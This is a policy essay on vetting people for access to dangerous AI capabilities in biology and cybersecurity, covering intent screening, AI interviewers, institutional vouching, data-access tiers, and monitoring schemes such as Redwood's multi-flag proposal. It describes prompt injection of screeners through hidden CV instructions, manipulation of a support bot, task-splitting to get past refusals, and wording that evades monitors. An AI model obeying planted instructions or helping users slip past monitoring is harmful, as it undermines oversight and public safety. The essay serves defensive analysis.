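Screening is much easier when a company can check its system's answers, as it can with systems that infer age from behaviour. In August 2025 YouTube began estimating American users' ages from signals such as what they watch and how long they have had their account. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced a similar system for ChatGPT that also uses the times of day when people are active. Adults whom these systems mistake for children can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document.

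Companies can measure the accuracy of an age-prediction system on people whose ages they have verified. Teenagers are also common enough to study, and most don't try to write like adults. An adult mistaken for a teenager temporarily loses some features and spends a few minutes correcting the error. Screening for intent is harder because attackers are rare and hide on purpose, and an honest person who is wrongly flagged can't clear themselves with a document.

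### Judging the request

A model might recognise a dangerous request even if it can't recognise a dangerous person. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is a benchmark that tests this with benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of a request for the same task. A good model should help fully with the benign version and limit its help with the other two. All three versions have the same subject and level of detail, because otherwise the malicious prompts might be more technical than the benign ones, and a model could score well by reacting to jargon.

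But the model can judge intent only from what the user writes. Someone who wants to break into a former employer's server can ask for help recovering access to a server he owns. A model that does well on the benchmark may stop careless or impulsive attackers, but a careful attacker will make the request look benign.

Some biosecurity designs avoid this problem by ignoring what users say about their purpose. In Wybitul's scheme, small expert modules inside the model would specialise in risky subjects, so the system could detect when an answer draws on one of those modules. This should avoid a weakness of separate monitors, which are often less capable than the model they check and may not understand everything it writes.

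*PEN-STACK* (2026), a set of tools for AI agents that design changes to genomes, includes a working screen of this kind. Before it issues any laboratory protocol, it reads specific fields, such as the organism and the function of the inserted gene, but never the free text in which a user might explain the project. If those fields contain nothing it can check, it marks the design as unassessed instead of clearing it. An AI that screens applications for access could do the same. It would look up the applicant's certificate number, ignore any emotional appeal about protecting hospitals, and report any missing reference.

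### Talking the screener round

Applicants can try to manipulate an AI that reads or listens to what they say. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that hackers got into other people's Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to change the email address on file.

An applicant to a trusted-access programme could hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve him. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes defences against this for hiring systems. Only a short list of authorised staff can change the hiring rule, and the software replaces the spaces in user-written text with a special marker so that the model can distinguish that text from its own instructions. This could help against hidden commands, but not against ordinary lies. If an applicant writes "I run security for a small clinic", the model still has to decide whether to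 believe it.

People may also exaggerate more to a machine. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes a study of hundreds of online job-seekers, who exaggerated considerably more when they knew that an AI would evaluate their recorded answers. The AI scored the exaggerators as highly as people who honestly described the same qualifications, while human evaluators generally marked the exaggerators down. But in an experiment with 144 pairs of interviewees and interviewers, people invented less about themselves when an AI helped with the assessment, and the human interviewers had trouble noticing most kinds of deception.

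The Georgia researchers found that applicants no longer exaggerated more for the AI once they knew what it was assessing. An AI company could likewise explain what it is assessing when it asks about skills, because a clear explanation helps honest people and the answers are fairly easy to check. If it did the same for questions about intent, an attacker would learn what to hide.

The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports two studies in which applicants reacted better to an employer when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection. Jabarian and Henkel's recruiters gave less weight to interviews that the AI had conducted and more to the language test, so they didn't simply defer to the AI. But human review of refusals mainly protects honest applicants. A reviewer who sees only refusals will miss any attacker the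 model approved, so a company would also need to review a random sample of approvals.

### Rehearsing with the same model

An attacker can practise on the company's public model, or on an open-weight one, as many times as he likes. He can ask it to play the interviewer and then tell him which answers sounded suspicious. Secret questions that change every time would stop him from memorising answers, but he could still learn how an honest applicant talks.

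Rehearsal is less of a problem for technical questions, because someone who has practised until he can answer any question about penetration testing has more or less become a penetration tester. The greater risk is that he gets answers from a model during the interview. A company could reduce that risk by supervising interviews for its highest tier of access.

Consistency can also help attackers. Jabarian and Henkel see it as a major advantage of AI interviewers, because differences between human recruiters add noise to hiring decisions. But different human interviewers might be fooled by different stories, while if the same model conducts every interview, a story that fools it once will probably fool it again, and attackers can share that story.

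Letting applicants choose their interviewer could make this worse, because an attacker would choose whichever one he had practised on. In the Philippines, 78% of applicants who had a choice picked the AI, and they scored somewhat lower on the language and reasoning tests than those who picked a human.

### Bias towards some names and AI-written text

Jabarian and Henkel's survey suggests that an AI interviewer can make some applicants feel more fairly treated, though its figure for human interviewers is based on only 22 complaints of discrimination. Tests of models that rank CVs are more worrying. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington changed the names on real CVs and found that three language models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with Black people in 9%. The models were less advanced than today's, but an AI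 company would still have to test its own screener this way before trusting it.

Models may also favour their own prose. In a 2025 simulation of hiring for 24 occupations, Xu, Li and Jiang found that applicants whose CVs were written by the model judging them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. At an AI company, a freelancer who wrote her own statement could lose out to an attacker who had the company's chatbot write one. Simple changes cut the bias in the simulation by more than half, and a company could avoid much of the rest by having the model extract facts from a statement instead of grading it.

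If the few companies that sell the most capable AI models bought the same screening product, someone it wrongly refused might have nowhere else to apply. A lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software to thousands of employers, illustrates this risk. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023 after employers that used the software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

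### What to hand over, and what to test

The evidence supports using a model for some of the work of checking whether an applicant's need is real. A model can ask a tester about a recent project, compare her answers with her certificates, and write a report that links each conclusion to something a reviewer can check. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that current voice agents probably suit high-volume, structured roles best. The article adds that the technology may soon help with many other kinds of hiring. There is no good basis yet for letting a model score an applicant's intentions, or for refusing someone because a model labeled her evasive.

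A company could learn more from a trial with mock attackers. It would recruit real security testers and biologists, secretly give some of them a harmful purpose to conceal, and pay those people a prize if they won approval. It would also recruit impostors with no relevant skills. All participants could rehearse with any model they liked. The company would then randomly assign them to a document check alone, with a human interview, or with an AI interview.

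The results for impostors and for real professionals with concealed plans should stay separate, because an interviewer could catch nearly all of the first group and none of the second. The trial would need nearly 400 people with a concealed plan in each group to distinguish a method that catches 60% of them from one that catches 50%. The company would have to test about 300 honest applicants without refusing any to be 95% confident that a method wrongly refuses no more than 1% of them. It would need more to compare people from different countries, or native and non-native English speakers.

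The participants would be acting, much like the volunteers who lied about mock crimes in the polygraph studies. A biologist hiding an invented plan for a $500 prize would have no real grudge and only a week to prepare. If the AI interviewer couldn't catch her, a company would have little reason to expect it to catch a virologist who was angry about losing a research programme and had prepared for a year.

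## Is it better to rely on institutions and on watching use?

A company that can't tell what an applicant intends can ask an organisation that knows the applicant, or it can grant access and monitor how the applicant uses it. Most of the detailed proposals for either approach come from biosecurity, where universities and laboratories are already accountable for their staff.

### Matching the check to the tool

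NTI's managed-access framework covers specialised biological AI tools, such as software that designs proteins or predicts how a virus will behave. NTI sorts these tools into four risk levels. A tool may belong at a higher level if its developer trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism. The check on users depends on the tool's risk level and on whether they download it or use it on the developer's servers.

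| Risk | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has tested by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
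| High | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

To count as an "identifiable, legitimate" user, a person needs little more than a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for using the tool, the person must also have a video call or present government ID, and give some evidence of belonging to the scientific community. To check a specific project, the developer looks at grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows the plans, but neither these checks nor the earlier ones assess the user's character.

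Downloads require more proof because someone who has the files can remove the safeguards and share the tool without being seen, so the only possible check is the one before the download.

Another advantage of tying access to a project is that access can end when the project does. If the virologist with a grudge had obtained access for the programme her institute later closed, the developer could have let that access lapse when the funding ended. She could still reapply for a new project.

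*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) is by an academic at the University of Virginia who praises NTI's framework but doubts that university laboratories will adopt it. Promotion committees reward researchers for releasing code and models openly, and a laboratory that hosts a tool has to pay to maintain it for years.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, would intervene earlier, by restricting the data that developers use to train such tools. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

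- Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.
- Level 1 covers data that could teach a model what viruses of animals, plants and fungi generally look like. Providers would manage access and log use.
- Level 2 covers traits such as the ability to jump from animals to people. Users would need an accredited identity and a hardware key.
- Level 3 covers how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and evade immunity. Someone would have to approve each use.
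- Level 4 covers variants that do these things better than known natural strains. Users would go through screening beforehand.

At the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing environment and take away only results that had passed a check.

Some evidence suggests that restricting data limits what models can do. Two large biological models whose developers left out certain viral data did noticeably worse on tasks involving those viruses. But the levels would apply only to new data. A model might also learn enough from plain gene sequences, which are in the lower levels, to undermine the scheme. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise it if that happened.

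### Lists instead of judgements

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) relies most heavily on institutions. Under this scheme, a researcher applies through her own university, hospital or company, which confirms who she is and what she wants the tool for, and vouches for her. The developer keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this, and sets stricter standards for more dangerous tools. After admitting a researcher, the developer screens what the tool produces and watches each user's behaviour over time.

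The developer would also refuse anyone on government sanctions or terrorism lists, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. Feldman and colleagues borrow this from banking, where a clerk doesn't have to judge whether a customer seems trustworthy. Bloomfield and colleagues give reasons to distrust such judgments in science too. Under American policy, scientists have had to say whether they "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment would make a pathogen more infectious, and ethics committees regularly weigh the pros and cons of studies far outside their members' expertise. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules clear enough that similar cases get the same answer, with a guaranteed deadline and a right of appeal.

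The poor record of character tests supports this preference. But watchlists are a weak filter, so screening depends mostly on the institutions, which Feldman and colleagues expect to evaluate "researchers and intent". Their scheme therefore still requires someone to judge intent, but it gives that task to people better placed to do it. A head of department who has worked with someone for ten years knows more about them than a reviewer who has only two days and a scan of their passport.

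Bloomfield and colleagues trust institutions less. They think full self-regulation is probably inappropriate here, because the bodies that fund or host research may not be objective about its risks. They propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and review the most worrying experiments, while institutional or regional committees handle the rest. This seems the better arrangement for the most dangerous tools, since a department that depends on a scientist's grants has a strong reason to approve her request for access.

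### When the institution is the problem

Vouching does little to stop insiders, because their institutions can vouch for them. If the FBI is right about Bruce Ivins, the man who mailed the anthrax letters worked at an Army institute. The virologist's head of department is ready to confirm her project by telephone. Feldman and colleagues concede that "no access control system fully solves the insider threat problem".

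A careless institution is easier to deal with, at least in principle. A developer can stop accepting the word of a university that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse its tools, and developers can share their exclusion lists so that the university can't switch to another one. However, acting only after repeated misuse is too slow if the first case could start a pandemic. The penalty also hurts every honest researcher at the university, which gives managers a reason to keep quiet about a suspicious colleague. It would be better to punish concealment more heavily than the misuse itself. OpenAI's requirement that organisations report suspected misuse within 24 hours could support such a rule.

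Some institutions would knowingly vouch for dangerous work. Anthropic's September 2026 report on scientists and other users it blocked, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity. The application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The researchers could easily have got a letter from their employer. Anthropic also mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist in such a programme could pass a perfect test of intent, and her colleagues could sincerely vouch for her.

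Refusing everyone from suspect institutions would also block legitimate research. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that a university could sponsor people who have no institution and take responsibility for their conduct. They would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, but a university lawyer might refuse a harmless stranger because the university would gain nothing and be blamed if something went wrong. They also argue that few unaffiliated people need the most dangerous biological tools, because a design is of little use without a laboratory to test it. That argument is fairly persuasive for virus design, although requiring an institution would shut out some of the small companies and independent researchers discussed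 earlier. The argument doesn't apply to cybersecurity, where a freelancer may need only a laptop.

Cybersecurity freelancers can point to their track record instead, but this can also mislead. Anthropic describes a member of an extortion group who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies he had broken into and extorted. Those payments would look the same on a CV as an honest researcher's.

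Vouching also weakens as each approved organisation passes access on to its staff and suppliers. The outsiders who got into Claude Mythos Preview reportedly did so through a contractor. David Lindner, a security chief quoted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), was not surprised. He thought thousands of people probably had access through the first few dozen companies.

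### How flags add up

The other approach is to judge people by what they do once they have access. In the scheme from Feldman and colleagues, software compares every sequence the tool produces with known pathogens and hazardous functions. Suppose two users generate sequences that resemble viral proteins. One has said she is developing an influenza vaccine, so a reviewer sees that the output fits her work and lets her continue. The other has said he is analysing mitochondrial genomes, the genes in the structures that power a cell. He has no obvious reason to produce viral proteins, so his case goes to a more thorough review, and the developer may freeze the output in the meantime.

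Most signals are weaker than this, so Feldman and colleagues would add up flagged outputs, unusual patterns of access and other mismatches until the total passes a threshold. A person would then examine the whole record, and software would never suspend anyone on its own.

Watching use lets the developer compare the applicant's stated purpose, which is only a claim on a form, with what the user later does. But attackers choose what to declare. Someone who wants viral proteins can say that he is working on a vaccine, and the virologist really does work on viruses. The comparison will mostly catch people who chose a poor cover story or changed their plans after getting access.

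Banks have long watched transactions in this way, and by rough estimates 70% to 95% of their alerts are false, though the data are poor. Only 2% to 10% of alerts lead to a report to the authorities, and reportedly less than a tenth of those reports are of immediate use to the police, which is fewer than ten for every 1,000 alerts. An AI company often has more information, because it can read a whole conversation where a bank may see little more than an amount and a payee. But attackers are probably much rarer than money launderers, which makes a larger share of alerts false.

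### Redwood's proposal

In 2024, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, described how a company could prevent disasters even if its systems for detecting misuse were weak. Redwood assumed that users could trick any single model into answering a dangerous question.

Its plan for biology starts by removing virology and related material from the main model's training data. A separate service would offer that knowledge to users who had shown a passport or passed a similar check, at perhaps five times the usual price. The higher price would discourage casual use and pay for supervision. Several AI monitors would read the questions and answers, and human specialists would check perhaps the most suspicious 1%. If they found someone seeking help with bioterrorism, the company would ban that person permanently and inform the FBI. It would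 also permanently ban anyone who even tried to trick the model past its safeguards.

The monitors don't have to be very good, because an attack would take many questions and the company has to catch only one. If an attack takes 100 questions and the monitors have an independent 5% chance of noticing each, the chance that they miss all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the company would catch the attacker about 99.4% of the time.

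Waiting for several flags would also protect honest users. If 100,000 of them asked 100 questions each, and the monitors wrongly flagged one question in 1,000, the rate in Redwood's example, about 9,500 would get at least one flag, but only about 15 would get three or more. Of ten attackers who each asked 100 harmful questions, about nine would get at least three flags.

These figures depend on each question having an independent chance of being flagged, which is too optimistic. An honest influenza researcher might be flagged every day for the same reason, while an attacker who finds wording that fools the monitors can keep using it. If half the attackers had found such wording and the monitors flagged 10% of the other half's questions, the average across all attackers would still be 5%, but the company would catch only half of them.

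Redwood wanted companies to test for this by having biologists and AI specialists try to get about 50 varied bioterrorism questions past the system. The system would pass only if it was very likely to catch them. Redwood also worried that if hundreds of people tried, one might get through by luck, so it proposed that a company with more than three open FBI investigations shut the service down or make it much more reliable.

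For hacking, Redwood expected less strict monitoring to be enough. It suggested that a company might keep the damage below $100 million by limiting criminal queries to 100,000. That limit looks far too loose now that a single instruction can set an AI agent working for hours.

Companies have since adopted much of this plan. Anthropic and OpenAI verify identities, run separate schemes for biology and monitor what members do. But Anthropic relies heavily on filters to protect its general models and doesn't ask every ordinary user for a passport. It may ask for one later if an account shows signs of resale or of use from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Some organisations are exempt from keeping records, which would defeat Redwood's human audits.

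Redwood suggested pausing access for users with many flagged questions until a person had reviewed them. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that Anthropic spent ten days mapping a hacking campaign after detecting it, and banned accounts as it identified them.

### What monitoring caught in 2026

The September report from Anthropic is the best public evidence of what such monitoring finds. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included suspected state spies, extortionists, spyware sellers and propagandists. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they don't show how common misuse is or what share of it the company catches. In a separate analysis, Anthropic reported banning 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules in the year to March 2026.

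Many of the users in the September report had a respectable cover story. One, whom Anthropic thinks worked for the Chinese defence industry, posed as an American defence manufacturer while designing a system to intercept torpedoes. A Russian procurement manager said a customer wanted magnetic sensors for civilian medical work. A researcher redesigning toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. An Iranian malware developer broke his project into harmless-looking web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently on these tasks.

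Anthropic often acted late. A researcher planning to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, though the company's filters had confined the work to its weakest models. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month using stolen API keys and broke into at least 14 organisations. Attackers can work much faster. One extortion group went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Someone using an account shared by a reseller's customers took about an hour to have Claude draft an entire grant application for research on relatives of smallpox.

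Bans didn't always last. The chikungunya grant came through an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts behind it, but the operator was back within days. The platform hid its users' conversations by going through a service that kept no records, and it later used more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse.

Stolen keys cause a different problem, because the company's records then point to the key's owner. The hacktivist deliberately mixed his requests with the owner's normal traffic. A monitor that compares behaviour with a declared purpose might detect the difference, but the company would still have the victim's name on file.

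Anthropic concludes that in highly technical dual-use work "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". It therefore wants trusted-access programmes that check people and institutions, filter answers and keep records of use. Anthropic runs such programmes, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its cases show that filters alone are not enough. They are weaker evidence of how well vetting works, because nearly all the users had ordinary, stolen or fraudulent accounts and had never applied for special access.

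### No known misuse of Mythos

Only one of the cases in the report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. The vetting may be the reason, but there are several other possible explanations.

The exception concerns Fable, which is open to the public and therefore has no vetting to test. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills to train its own model. It gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and got what it wanted from Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model instead. It then released GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that researchers later used to attack Firefox.

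Mythos also had few customers. Project Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations by June. If one organisation in 1,000 contained an attacker, even a random selection of 200 would have an 82% chance of including none. Many criminals may not have needed Mythos either, since weaker models were good enough.

Anthropic also cannot report misuse that it failed to notice. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the outsiders who got into Mythos Preview still had access when the story broke, about two weeks after they first used it. Anthropic might have spotted them sooner if they had used it for hacking, but their continued access shows that an absence of known misuse is weak evidence that none has occurred.

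One case in the September report is more encouraging. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. It attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and stole several customers' keys, but never reached the model. This is evidence that Anthropic's security held against one determined group. The group was trying to break in, though, so the case doesn't show how well Anthropic would screen an applicant with genuine credentials.

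### When there is too little to watch

Monitoring works best when an attack takes many visible steps. Redwood thought it possible, though unlikely, that between one and 30 very good answers could be enough for a biological attack. If a company had a 5% chance of noticing each question, it would catch 79% of attackers who needed 30 answers, 40% of those who needed ten, and 5% of those who needed one. As models improve, they can do more of the work in each answer, so attackers will probably need to ask fewer questions.

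A company can block suspicious answers before the user sees them, but then it must again judge a single request, and an honest vaccine researcher and an attacker may write the same words. If it lets the answer through and investigates afterwards, it can't undo the disclosure by banning the user. In cybersecurity the company may still be able to warn the victim or help repair the flaw, but in biology the attacker may already have everything they needed from the model.

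Attackers can also move their work out of an AI company's view. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, test-fired a rocket, and came back within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that runs offline without Claude. A Chinese military researcher ran a separate model on an internal network while he used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences. In cases like these, each AI company sees only part of the project, and none sees the work on the user's own computer.

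Institutions can sometimes see activity that an AI company can't. After asking a model about a virus, a person still has to order materials and use a laboratory, where a biosafety officer or a colleague may notice. A hacker may be able to do the remaining work on a computer at home, where an institution is less likely to notice it.
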